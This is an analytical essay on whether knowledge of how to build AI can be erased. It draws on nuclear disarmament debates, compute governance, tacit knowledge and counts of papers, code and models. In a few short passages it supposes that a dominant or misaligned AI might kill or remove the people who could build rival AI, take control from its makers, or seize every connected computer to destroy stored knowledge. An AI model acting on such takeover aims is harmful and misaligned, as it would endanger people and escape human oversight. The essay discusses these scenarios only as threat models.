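# Can the knowledge of how to build AI be erased?

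## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Almost all current artificial intelligence is built with machine learning. An engineer sets up a network of adjustable numbers, rather than writing rules for the computer to follow, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers on many examples until the network performs a task well. For more than a decade, researchers have explained how to do this in public papers, textbooks, free courses and shared code, and some companies let anyone download finished models. Many people conclude that this knowledge is now permanent and that no government, company or machine could erase it.

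In a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote that plutonium is hard to come by, whereas AI is only maths and code, and anyone can learn to build it from thousands of free courses, books, papers and videos. He thought that stopping its spread would take something like a world government watching every computer, and he meant this as a reason not to try. But someone who did want to end humanity's capacity to build AI might conclude that, if nobody can remove the knowledge from the world, the remaining option is to remove the people who hold it. That might be a government, or it might be an already dominant AI that, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?*, would rather not face the next superintelligence humans build.

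As an argument, this comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The knowledge of how to build AI sits in a very large number of places: documents, code, downloaded models and people's heads.
2. Nobody can destroy all of them.
3. Whoever still holds the knowledge can use it to rebuild AI.
4. So anyone who wants to end the capacity to build AI has to remove or control the people who hold the knowledge.

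Counting papers, code repositories, downloads and trained people can show whether the copies are numerous. It is harder to check whether anyone could destroy them all, because nobody has tried, and the evidence is mostly argument from how widely the copies have spread. Experiments can help show whether people who hold the knowledge can rebuild a working system. A tester gives competent people the published record, keeps them away from anyone who has done the work before, and sees whether they succeed. Interviews with designers, histories of technical programmes and cases of lost skill also provide evidence. The step to removing people is an inference, so it should be checked mainly by examining its logic, but history is also relevant because governments have killed, expelled and scattered experts.

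The inference has a gap, because a person who knows how to build a large model cannot build one without computers. Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification, such as "given the other things they need". With that added, taking away those other things becomes an alternative to taking away the people. How good an alternative it is depends on how we define knowledge, rebuilding and ending a capacity.

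### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what someone can set down in words, formulas, diagrams or code, so others can store and copy it without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", a definition from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that Carrigan quotes in *Learning to build the bomb* (2007). People acquire tacit knowledge by practice or from somebody who already has it, and Carrigan adds that learning from someone works best in person.

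Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge, and *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses it too. Most people can ride, but few could explain how they do it, and parents don't teach children with a long list of instructions. People would go on cycling much as before if every book about it were burned. But if a generation grew up without bicycles, books would be a poor substitute for learning from someone who could already ride.

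Training a model also takes intuition that comes from experience. During training, the software reports the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. The loss should fall, but sometimes it jumps, and an engineer has to judge whether the run will recover or fail. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, compare the loss curve to a heartbeat trace and say that people develop an intuition for it by studying many runs. They sort spikes into those that recover fast, those that recover slowly and those that never fully recover, and they admit that most of their explanations are educated guesses. Checking the data used just before a spike often doesn't reveal the cause, because the trouble tends to start many steps earlier. Google's introductory course also tells learners to use their intuition about loss curves.

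While training BLOOM, an openly released language model, however, the same engineers learned a lesson that none of them could have written down beforehand but that afterwards fit in a sentence. Before the main run, they made many attempts to train a smaller version with 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and could not stop it from going wrong early on. They came to think that the main causes were a number format with too little tolerance for large values and a lot of garbage in the data. With a different format, cleaner data and one extra layer, the full model of 176 billion parameters trained with a single spike, from which it recovered in 200 steps.

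Knowledge that has not been written down is different from knowledge that perhaps cannot be, and much of the tacit knowledge in machine learning seems to be the first kind. People have since written some of it down. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online textbook, describes how engineers training models such as Meta's OPT-175B watched dashboards around the clock, and after a bad spike wound the run back a few hundred steps, skipped the data that caused the problem and restarted. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without winding back once. The AI company Hugging Face has published a free manual of nearly 100 pages on large-scale training, which draws on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. Language models may eventually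 write down some of this knowledge themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes having them learn from experts' decisions and state the underlying know-how in ordinary language.

But written instructions usually take tacit knowledge to interpret and adapt, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out, so the expert's time is a bottleneck however many copies of the manual exist. The published record of machine learning is also incomplete. Lewis Tunstall, who trains models at Hugging Face, says in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Theory does not fill the gaps either. One researcher told MIT Technology Review (2024) that people in the field often compare it to physics at the start of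 the twentieth century, with many experimental results that nobody completely understands.

The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge makes the premises hard to hold together. Explicit knowledge fits the first two well, because files are easy to copy and hard to find. But if explicit knowledge is also enough for rebuilding, then removing today's experts achieves little, because newcomers can learn from the files, and the conclusion has to cover everyone able to read them. If rebuilding also takes tacit knowledge, the experts matter a great deal. But then the knowledge that matters is held in far fewer places than premise 1 suggests, and it might be lost without anyone harming the people who have it.

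### What it takes to build a modern model

A builder starts with an architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, what calculation each layer performs and how the layers connect. Hardly anyone designs one from scratch. Builders who start from a proven design benefit from years of other people's debugging. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its small language model SmolLM3, notes that the Chinese Qwen team began from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and that Kimi K2 began from DeepSeek-V3.

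The next part is training code, which splits the work across many chips and keeps them synchronized. Builders can download this too. The core of Megatron-LM, a widely used package, has about 93,000 lines, while TorchTitan, a newer one, has about 7,000.

Building a model also takes data. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but it still trained on 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face rates choosing and cleaning data as by far the most influential part of the work, after the speed at which a team can try things. The right choices are not obvious; for example, training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, because the papers are written in a narrow academic style, unlike the varied text that models learn best from.

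All this runs on specialised chips, and frontier developers (those making the most capable models at a given date) need thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, at about $500,000. The chips' work is usually measured as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the paper gives a figure of roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek-R1. Thousands of chips also use so much electricity that the paper lists power consumption among the clues inspectors could use to find a hidden data centre.

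Last, building AI takes a team, though it can be small. Dozens of contributors spent a year preparing and training BLOOM. Hugging Face now estimates that two or three people with enough compute could carry out the main training of a model like Llama 3, with a few more people needed for each added speciality. Those people would need experience. Hugging Face's playbook calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams improve by training often, and the company had to restart a SmolLM3 run after a trillion tokens.

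Training produces model weights, a set of numbers that can be stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model, or train it further for a new purpose, without repeating the original training. An open-weight model is one whose makers release the weights publicly.

The capacity to build AI is all of this together, plus the will to use it. The argument from countless copies applies directly to architecture, code, data and weights, because they are information, but not to chips and power stations, which cannot be copied like files.

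### Three levels of knowing how

"Knowing how to build AI" can mean at least three things, and people arguing about the claim slide between them easily.

Someone may know how to train a small network, such as one that sorts photographs or predicts house prices. Free courses teach this, and a student can do it on an ordinary laptop. The thousands of courses and videos that Andreessen cites are good evidence that no one can erase knowledge at this level, but much weaker evidence that no one can erase the knowledge of how to build larger networks.

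Reproducing a published large model is a different task. BLOOM was one such attempt. Hugging Face started the project because it worried that the knowledge behind OpenAI's GPT-3 would end up locked inside a few companies. The project produced a working model of the same size after a year of collective effort and the string of failed runs described above. Reproducing a model now takes considerably fewer people, but they still have to obtain the compute.

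Matching the current frontier is harder still, partly because some of the problems only appear at that scale, so a person cannot practise on them at home. *LLM training at scale*, a set of engineering notes by Glenn Lockwood, lists silent data corruption, in which hardware returns wrong results without reporting an error, and training spread over several data centres. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the skills to contribute to research that advances the frontier. That is still a lot of people, but far fewer than the millions who might pick up the basics.

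The claim can therefore hold at one level and fail at another. It is almost certainly true for small networks, and it looks plausible for published large models as long as somebody has the chips. For frontier models, it is unclear how much of the knowledge would survive the loss of the people now doing the work.

The levels also change over time. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less compute, has historically cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If a model takes C operations today, an equally capable one takes C/3<sup>t</sup> after t years. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1's requirement of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would drop below 10<sup>22</sup> in between five and six years, a four-hundredfold reduction. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer,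 the architecture behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven by itself. A modest group can therefore come to reproduce what were once frontier models. But these reductions depend on continued research, so knowledge that merely survives in an archive does not come to need less compute.

### Erasing, decaying, blocking, abandoning

The word "ending" also needs a definition, because a society can lose or give up a technology in several ways, and the premises about copies concern only one of them.

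Erasing knowledge means getting rid of the documents, code, weights and memories. According to premises 1 and 2, this is impossible, which is very probably true for explicit knowledge at the lower levels.

Skill can also decay even if every document survives. Practitioners retire without training successors, and the people who still read the manuals cannot do the work described in them. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this could go far enough to amount to uninvention, meaning that making the technology again would require reinventing it. They apply the idea to nuclear weapons while granting that the physics textbooks would survive, so uninvention in their sense does not require erasure. Whether machine learning skill would fade in the same way is uncertain. If teams get better by training models often, they presumably get worse when they stop, but that is a guess about how fast skill fades in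 a young field.

Blocking use leaves documents and skills in place but restricts the computing power needed to apply them. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and keep any cluster larger than sixteen H100s or their equivalent inside monitored facilities. A harsher scheme, which they describe but do not adopt, would decommission existing chips and the supply chain behind them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. The proposed agreement would also forbid some research and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. In a loose sense that is "controlling the people who hold the knowledge", but the phrase could cover anything from a legal ban on certain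 experiments to killing everyone who could run them.

Abandonment means that people stop making a thing even though they know how and could get the means. Carrigan mentions that South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s but kept its nuclear energy industry.

In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses "containment" to mean the ability to control, limit or, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. This definition doesn't require anyone to forget anything. In practice, the four outcomes differ in how long they take to reverse. A government can reverse an abandonment by changing its mind, provided the equipment and the people are still around. Undoing a block takes as long as getting hold of chips, which could be weeks if they are sitting in a monitored building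 and years if somebody has dismantled the factories. Recovering from decay means relearning a craft from written records, which would not exist after true erasure.

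## The argument that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented

People were making this argument about nuclear weapons decades before anyone made it about AI. In 1981 the defence secretary John Nott conceded in the British Parliament that the world might have been safer if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. "However, they cannot be disinvented", he added, and the government had to deal with things as they were (Hansard, 1981). Thatcher (1986), in *Open letter on nuclear disarmament*, gave much the same answer to Bruce Kent of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The phrase is still in use. Skeffington and Stirrup (2026), in *The Deterrence Theory of Sir Michael Quinlan*, put it first in their list of principles for modern deterrence.

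Nott and Thatcher were defending Britain's own weapons at a time when the Soviet Union had far more of them. Whether the knowledge lasts hardly matters to that defence, which requires only that other countries have the weapons now and would keep them whatever Britain did. This is roughly what the UK government still says. The permanence of the knowledge becomes important only when someone proposes that every country disarm. The argument is then that the knowledge of how to make bombs would outlast the bombs, so any country that had given them up could make them again, and in a bad enough war some country would. Abolition would therefore be futile, because it wouldn't last, or dangerous, because it would end with a country making bombs during a war. Thatcher made this argument too, telling the broadcaster ITN that even a conventional war would start "a race to make them".

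The American strategist Thomas Schelling examined the danger in more detail in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). Abolition had recently become respectable in Washington, after Henry Kissinger and three other elder statesmen endorsed it in the Wall Street Journal, and Schelling complained that hardly anyone was asking whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer. He pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and that governments invented, built and used them before the war ended.

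Schelling thought the useful question about a disarmed country was how many weapons it could produce and how soon. He compared such a country to Switzerland, which he said did not really have an army but could have one within a day of deciding to. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs. He thought a disarmed India might need a few weeks or less to rebuild some, depending on how ready it kept its staff and supplies. A government could also cheat by hiding plutonium, since enough for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. He expected responsible governments to do this because each would assume that the others had.

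If war then broke out or looked likely, Schelling argued, countries would rush to rearm, and the first to finish might bomb the sites where its enemies were still working. Or it might threaten to bomb them, and send in inspectors to find their people, laboratories and hidden material. He concluded that it would be "a nervous world", in which a dozen or so countries would have plans to rebuild their weapons at very short notice, so every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

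Knowledge matters less here than the slogan suggests. Schelling's disarmed countries have what he calls a mobilization base, which includes trained staff, laboratories, equipment and probably some hidden plutonium. The Americans started in 1940 with neither the base nor the knowledge of how to make a bomb, whereas India already has both. The gap between five years and a few weeks therefore doesn't show how much time the knowledge alone would save.

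### The penny-farthing

Ward Wilson, an American writer who campaigns for abolition, grants that nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons but says this is beside the point. He argues that nobody has ever disinvented anything, yet technologies disappear all the time, either because something better comes along or because people realise they were a bad idea. The penny-farthing, a bicycle with one huge wheel and one tiny one, was hard to mount and dangerous to fall off. People stopped riding it when bicycles with two equal wheels came along, although anyone could still have built one.

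In *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, Wilson argues that knowledge and technology last in different ways. People carefully preserve even useless knowledge, such as the details of ancient religious practices, but throw out useless machines. His military example is the hand mortar, a wide-barrelled gun from the 1600s that fired grenades. A soldier had to light the grenade's fuse, push it down the barrel, pick up the gun, aim and fire before the grenade went off. Armies abandoned the weapon without needing a treaty. The psychologist David Barash and a co-author make the same case on the website Common Dreams and add the Stanley Steamer, a steam-powered car that sold more than ten thousand between 1897 and 1927. Their wording overlaps so heavily with Wilson's that the two articles are better treated as one argument.

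Wilson is right about the logic. The survival of the knowledge doesn't imply that anyone will keep using it, though people who say "you can't disinvent the bomb" often talk as if it did.

His examples are less convincing, because nearly all of them are technologies that were replaced. People who gave up penny-farthings and steam cars still had other bicycles and cars. The hand mortar comes closest to a weapon that armies dropped without replacing, but its problem was the fuse, and armies went back to firing grenades from guns once they had impact fuses. People could also give up penny-farthings without worrying that a hostile neighbour had secretly kept one.

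Much therefore depends on Wilson's claim that nuclear weapons are not very useful. He argues that they are far too big for most targets, that the radiation can blow back over the side that used them, and that nobody has found an occasion to use one since 1945. He guesses that 95 per cent of targets are the size of a building or smaller, but admits that he made the figure up. Supporters of deterrence would reply that the weapons are useful because they prevent war, so the fact that none has been used since 1945 counts in their favour. Neither side can prove much, since we cannot rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons.

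MacKenzie, whose sociological work with Spinardi on tacit knowledge appeared above, gave a more careful version of the obsolescence argument in the London Review of Books in January 1997. He wrote that precise conventional missiles could by then destroy many of the targets that planners had once assigned to nuclear warheads, and that the United States and its allies had far stronger conventional forces than any likely enemy. Both points seem fair for the United States in 1997. But a country that expects to lose a conventional war has more reason to want nuclear weapons, and so does a country whose superiority is slipping. Britain has not abandoned them, and Skeffington and Stirrup note that it recently announced the purchase of twelve aircraft that can carry them.

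### Skill and materials that do not last

MacKenzie also thinks the premise is partly false, because written knowledge lasts but skill dies with the people who have it unless they pass it on. His evidence comes mostly from interviews with bomb designers and the histories of weapons programmes. He concludes that if countries stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for a couple of generations, making them again would be much harder than most people assume, especially the small warheads that fit on missiles, but he does not say it would be impossible.

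Some of the materials would not last either. Modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas that makes the explosion much larger and allows the warhead to be much smaller. Half of any stock of tritium decays in a little over twelve years. MacKenzie imagines a country that hides some of its warheads throughout an agreed twenty-year phase-out of all nuclear weapons. He calculates from published figures that, without fresh tritium, a warhead designed to explode with the force of hundreds of thousands of tons of chemical explosive might yield only 500 tons, a fortieth of the yield of the Nagasaki bomb.

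This is a good answer to worries about a secret stock of modern warheads, but only a partial answer to Schelling. Crude bombs don't need tritium. Early ones needed polonium, which decays even faster, so their makers needed regular access to a reactor. But the plutonium in Schelling's freezer would still be usable decades later, and MacKenzie himself reports that the United States could not find 2.8 tons of plutonium that should have been in its arsenal. He assumes that this was a bookkeeping error, but with gaps of that size, inspectors could not rule out that someone had hidden enough for a few bombs.

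Skill also takes decades to die out, and a war could come five years after disarmament. A government that feared such a war would presumably keep its designers in practice, as Schelling expected. The decay of skill that MacKenzie describes therefore helps most when the world is already calm enough for governments to let their experts retire without replacing them.

### Irreversibility by degrees

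In diplomacy, the dispute is now about whether disarmament can be "irreversible", a word that the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted in 2000. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. At one end of the scale, a country takes its warheads apart but keeps the pieces. Further along, it also gives up the factories. Further still, it limits or closes its civil nuclear industry, because a country with reactors and fuel plants can rearm more easily than one without. Ritchie concedes that nothing on this scale guarantees permanent disarmament, because a state that wanted nuclear weapons again, whatever the time, difficulty and cost, could probably get them. He aims to make disarmament hard enough to reverse, rather than impossible to reverse.

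To get there, he says, a country has to take apart everything that produces the weapons, including but not limited to knowledge. Drawing on research into how large technologies come to an end, he lists four components: materials (such as plants and equipment), competencies (know-how and practical skill), meanings (such as the belief that a great power needs the bomb) and institutions (such as military careers and government offices). If a country only breaks the links between these components, someone can reconnect them. Rebuilding becomes very difficult when the components no longer exist, because the plants are gone, the people who could run them have died and nobody sees the point of the weapons any more. A country can also set up new institutions to prevent rebuilding. Ritchie's example is the end of nuclear testing, which now has its own treaty organisation and a worldwide network of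 monitoring stations.

Ritchie's main evidence is the decline of the American weapons complex in the 1990s. Nobody had decided to dismantle it, but senior politicians and officers lost interest after the Soviet Union collapsed. Nuclear careers in the armed services no longer looked attractive. The Defense Department merged its nuclear agency into a new one with three other missions, and the laboratories were losing expertise. Ritchie describes this as a gradual drift, but critics at the time called it "erosion by design", a deliberate policy of shrinking the complex.

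The case shows how quickly an enormous organisation can begin to deteriorate when its funders lose interest. But the government still wanted a large arsenal, so it reversed the decline once it noticed. The example therefore covers only the early stages of unmaking, in a country that had never meant to disarm. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has ever given up its weapons. South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal, comes closest.

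In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, calls irreversibility "simply a fiction". He argues that if people could build nuclear weapons from scratch once, they could do it again, and that it would be "vastly easier" the second time because everyone now knows it can be done and many people understand the basics. He is interested in how hard rearmament would be, how long it would take and what it would cost, but he considers these all matters of degree.

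Ritchie says the same thing, so the two men disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. They differ mostly over whether making rearmament harder is a good idea, and Ford thinks it can be a bad one. He says the United States dismantled thousands of weapons quickly after the Cold War because it kept others in storage in case things went wrong, and that it would have moved much more slowly without that reserve.

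Later in the same speech, Ford complains that the United States shrank its weapons factories so far that it can no longer produce significant numbers of new warheads, and that restoring them is difficult, slow and expensive. If a country with working laboratories, experienced staff and a large arsenal to study struggles to do this, "vastly easier" must be too strong as a general description of rebuilding. The claim is more believable for a few crude bombs than for a modern arsenal, as MacKenzie's argument would also suggest.

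### The race to rearm

Wilson's argument works only if nuclear weapons stay useless after people have given them up, and defenders of deterrence think a serious war would make them useful again at once. Ford says countries acquire nuclear weapons because they think they need them, not by accident. Aaron Miles (2018), in *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament*, doubts that countries could convince one another that they would rather lose a major war than rearm. In the Second World War, few people understood what a nuclear weapon could do or how to build one, yet Germany sought the bomb and the United States built and used it. In a future war everyone would know, and each side would want to rearm first and use its new weapons to stop the other from catching up. Miles concludes that abolition might raise the risk of nuclear war more than any other single act, and that the only safe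 way to eliminate nuclear weapons is to end war first.

A commenter on Miles's article reasonably objected that a war in which somebody builds a bomb and uses it would be terrible, but not on the scale of an exchange between two countries with thousands of missiles on alert. Miles compares how likely nuclear use would be in the two worlds but says little about how much damage it would do. On the commenter's view, a higher chance of a much smaller catastrophe could still be an improvement.

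Wilson also answers that rearmament would protect a disarmed world. He argues that if a rogue leader built bombs in secret, the former nuclear powers would rebuild theirs in about six months, perhaps in as little as 90 days, and nobody could conquer the world in that time. In the 1980s the writer Jonathan Schell had already proposed that every former nuclear power keep the ability to rebuild, so that no one would gain by cheating, and Ford finds a similar idea in an American plan of 1946. Ford doubts that relying on rearmament would work, and so did Schelling.

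I think Wilson and Schelling disagree about how much a short lead would be worth. Wilson pictures one cheat against everyone else, with no hope of occupying the world in three months. In Schelling's scenario, two sides are already at war, and the first to finish needs only to hit the places where the other is still building. A lead of a few weeks might be decisive in that case, which Wilson doesn't address. But Schelling's few weeks and Wilson's 90 days are both guesses, and both assume countries that have kept most of what they need, so we can't learn much from either about a country that has lost its plants and its people.

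### Which parts carry over to AI

The logic of Wilson's reply also applies to AI, since people might stop using it even if the knowledge of how to build it lasts forever. But he expects people to abandon a technology because it is both dangerous and not very useful, and it is hard to call AI not very useful when people use it every day and companies pay for it. His examples are not encouraging either. A better bicycle replaced the penny-farthing, and if AI followed that pattern, people would abandon today's models for more capable ones.

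A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, may be an exception. If such a system were powerful enough to take control from its makers, it would do them more harm than good, and a government that was sure of this in advance would have no reason to build it. But governments and companies would have to agree on the point at which AI becomes dangerous, and each might hope that its own system would turn out differently.

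The argument from decay applies only partly to AI. A stored model does not decay as the tritium in a warhead does, because its owner can copy the file again before a disk fails. The skills of AI engineers might fade, as MacKenzie thinks those of bomb designers would, but he thinks this would take a couple of generations, and modern machine learning is younger than that.

Schelling's worry about rearmament carries over most directly to AI. If the leading countries agreed to stop training large models, each would still have engineers, stored data and probably a great many chips doing other work. Schelling's question would then be how capable a model each country could train, and how soon after deciding to. In a crisis, every government would have to consider that its rivals might already have restarted, and unlike the bomb-makers of 1940, all of them would know that such a model can be built.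 How fast they could restart would depend largely on whether the agreement had left the chips in place.

Ritchie's distinction matters to the argument that, because knowledge lasts, the people who have it must be removed. Anyone who insists that humanity must never be able to build AI again is asking for absolute irreversibility, which he thinks is unattainable for nuclear weapons. Someone who would settle for making it slow and difficult, and who could keep watch in the meantime, has more choices. Schelling's inspectors, searching for an enemy's means of rearming, look for people, laboratories and fissile material. If they could find and keep control of all the fissile material, they would not need to find the physicists as well.

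## Where machine learning knowledge is stored, and how many copies exist

Premise 1 of the argument, that the knowledge sits in a very large number of places, is the easiest to check, because people have counted papers, code, models, courses and experts. All the counts are large, but most measure how many different works exist, while the argument depends on how many copies there are of the fairly few works that a builder would use.

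### Papers and textbooks

The broadest count of papers comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. It counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. Even if output had stayed at the 2013 level, the total for 2013 through 2024 would exceed 1.2 million. About 62,500 of the 2024 papers were counted under repositories such as arXiv, the free website where machine learning researchers usually post their work first. The number on arXiv is probably higher, since a paper that later appears in a journal can be counted under the journal instead.

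Software classified the publications for this count by looking for AI topics in their catalogue entries, so the total includes work on logic and robotics that would not help anyone train a language model. Much of the rest has had little influence. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, remark that scientists hardly ever cite most of what their colleagues publish, and that few people besides the authors probably read it. Someone who wanted to build a large model might need only a few hundred papers, so losing the other million would hardly matter. Those few hundred are also the ones that people have downloaded, printed and summarised most often.

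Textbooks collect the same material in a form beginners can follow. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free online textbook with runnable code, lists about 500 universities in 70 countries that have used it. Printed books survive power cuts and deleted accounts, but they go out of date. The standard textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, came out in 2016, a year before the transformer, so it doesn't cover the architecture behind today's language models.

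### Code and models

Stanford HAI counted about 5.58 million AI projects in 2025 on GitHub, the website where most programmers share code, up from 1,549 in 2011. Most are personal experiments that nobody else looks at. Only 206,880, about one in 27, had at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. But the count leaves out Gitee and GitCode, which many Chinese programmers use.

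Code also takes up very little space. The core of Megatron-LM, the training package described earlier, has about 93,000 lines. At forty characters a line, that is less than four megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. Programmers who copy a project from GitHub normally get its whole history too, so their working copies also serve as backups. Download figures are a poor guide to how many such copies exist. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write training code, gets tens of millions of downloads a month, but automated testing systems account for many of them, because they install a fresh copy for each test and then delete it.

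Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). Few of these are independent work. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that 151,448 of them derive from the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and that users were adding around 200 more a day. A derivative may be the same model compressed to fit a smaller computer, or trained a little further on somebody's own data. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, puts the number of main models on which the rest depend at about 1,500. In the download data that Stanford HAI analysed, the 200 most popular models in each week accounted for about half of all downloads.

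Releasing a model also may not reveal how it was made. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that public availability does not necessarily mean meaningful openness. Anyone who downloads the weights can use them, but without the data and the training code, they have only part of the method for making the model.

### People

Stanford HAI's counts of AI authors and inventors come from a company called Zeki, which identifies them by their work, such as papers, datasets and models. In 2025 it found 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries in the table add up to about 523,000. China is not included, although Chinese researchers contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, so the world total must be much higher.

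Many of these people have never trained a language model. Their most common specialities include healthcare, image processing and software engineering. Few organisations train leading models, too. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95 notable models that the research group Epoch AI listed for 2025, and only one came from a university working alone. Scher and colleagues' estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research is therefore compatible with a count of half a million authors and inventors.

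Looser counts give bigger numbers. The sixteen major AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had about 101,000 attendances in 2025, including some online, with each person counted once per conference attended. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025. Coursera, an online education company, says that more than 4.8 million people have signed up for the machine learning course that Andrew Ng launched there in 2012, though most people who sign up for free online courses never finish them.

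The number of people who hold the knowledge varies greatly across the three levels of know-how. Several million have at least started to learn how to train a small network. The people who could help reproduce a published large model are presumably a fraction of the authors and inventors, though nobody seems to have counted them. The only estimate for the frontier, by Scher and colleagues, is a guess whose upper end is ten times its lower end.

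### Archives built to last

Most of these copies exist because somebody is using them, but a few organisations also store code to preserve it. Software Heritage, a non-profit project started by the French research institute Inria, collects public source code from GitHub and similar sites and now holds more than 20 billion files. It gives each file an identifier calculated from the file's contents, so a later reader can check that nobody has altered it. The archive is on ordinary servers, which someone has to keep powered and supplied with new disks.

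GitHub's Arctic Code Vault needs much less upkeep. On 2 February 2020 GitHub took a snapshot of its active public projects, printed about 21 terabytes of it as tiny patterns of dots on 186 reels of film, and put the reels in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. The film's makers expect it to last 500 to 1,000 years. Each reel includes a guide in ordinary writing that explains how to decode the rest.

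A reader would need to get into the mine, magnify and photograph the film, and write a program to turn the dots back into files. They would then have code for training transformers, including an early version of Megatron-LM. But the snapshot predates the GPT-3 paper by nearly four months, and GitHub left out binary files larger than 100 kilobytes, which rules out model weights of any useful size. Most training code relies on Nvidia's software to control the chips, and Nvidia has never published the source code for much of it. The reader would have to write replacement software for whatever chips they had.

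Hastily organised rescues may matter as much as planned archives. Talisman's essay *When the Commons Disappears* recounts how roughly 8,000 web pages and 3,000 datasets vanished from American government websites in early 2025. Within weeks, librarians and data specialists had organised the Data Rescue Project, whose more than 500 volunteers have since preserved 2,968 datasets from 97 government offices. This is limited evidence about AI, because the government only took down its own copies and did not try to stop anyone from keeping others, and some of the rescued datasets may never have been in danger. But it shows how quickly outsiders can copy public data once they think its owner might delete it.

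### Why shared causes matter more than the number of copies

The usual argument for premise 2 is that there are too many copies to destroy. Suppose there are n copies, and each has a probability q of being lost over some period. If the losses are independent, the probability of losing all of them is q<sup>n</sup>. With q = 0.99 and a thousand copies, that is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004, so at least one copy will almost certainly survive even though each has only a 1% chance.

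The weak point is independence. Suppose there is also a probability c of a single event that destroys every copy at once. The probability of total loss becomes

c + (1 − c)q<sup>n</sup>.

With c = 0.01 and the other numbers unchanged, this is 0.01004, or about 1%. A million copies instead of a thousand would leave it at about 1%, since extra copies reduce only the second term. With these numbers, the shared cause becomes the bigger danger once there are about 460 copies.

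The figures are made up, but they show why the three million repositories on Hugging Face offer little reassurance. If the company closed or a court ordered it to delete everything, they would all disappear at once, leaving only the copies people had downloaded. It is more useful to ask which events could destroy which stores. A government order can remove files from the big hosting companies but not from a hard drive in somebody's desk. Malicious software that spread through every network could destroy data on connected machines, but not printed books or film in a mine. A large nuclear war would destroy many data centres and kill many experts, but many textbooks and laptops would probably survive. None of these events would destroy every kind of store, so the variety of stores is better evidence for premise 2 than their number.

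Neglect could destroy nearly all the digital copies. Hard drives tend to fail within about a decade, so digital knowledge survives only as long as people keep copying it. Millions of people now do this without thinking about it, because they use the files. If everyone stopped using them for fifty years, the copies would fail because nobody had replaced them, and little might remain beyond the books, the film and whatever archivists had maintained.

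Deliberate destruction is also a shared cause of loss, because the same searcher is looking for every copy, but it is hard to do thoroughly. A searcher who finds 99% of a thousand copies has still missed ten, and the owner of any one of those can make a thousand more in an afternoon. The search would therefore have to be nearly perfect and continue indefinitely. No government has attempted this for a body of knowledge so widely held. An AI that controlled every connected computer might get much further than a government could, but it would still have to find unconnected drives kept in desks, and nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability that it would succeed.

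### Model weights as a store of knowledge

Readers need some prior knowledge to use papers and code. A language model's weights store much of the same material, learned from papers, code and textbooks during training, and the model can answer questions about it. Someone with a suitable computer and a downloaded model can ask it to explain a paper, write a training script, or suggest why the loss has jumped, and can ask again if the first suggestion fails. The answers are sometimes wrong and don't cover anything after the training data ends, but a beginner would still get more help from a good model than from an archive on film.

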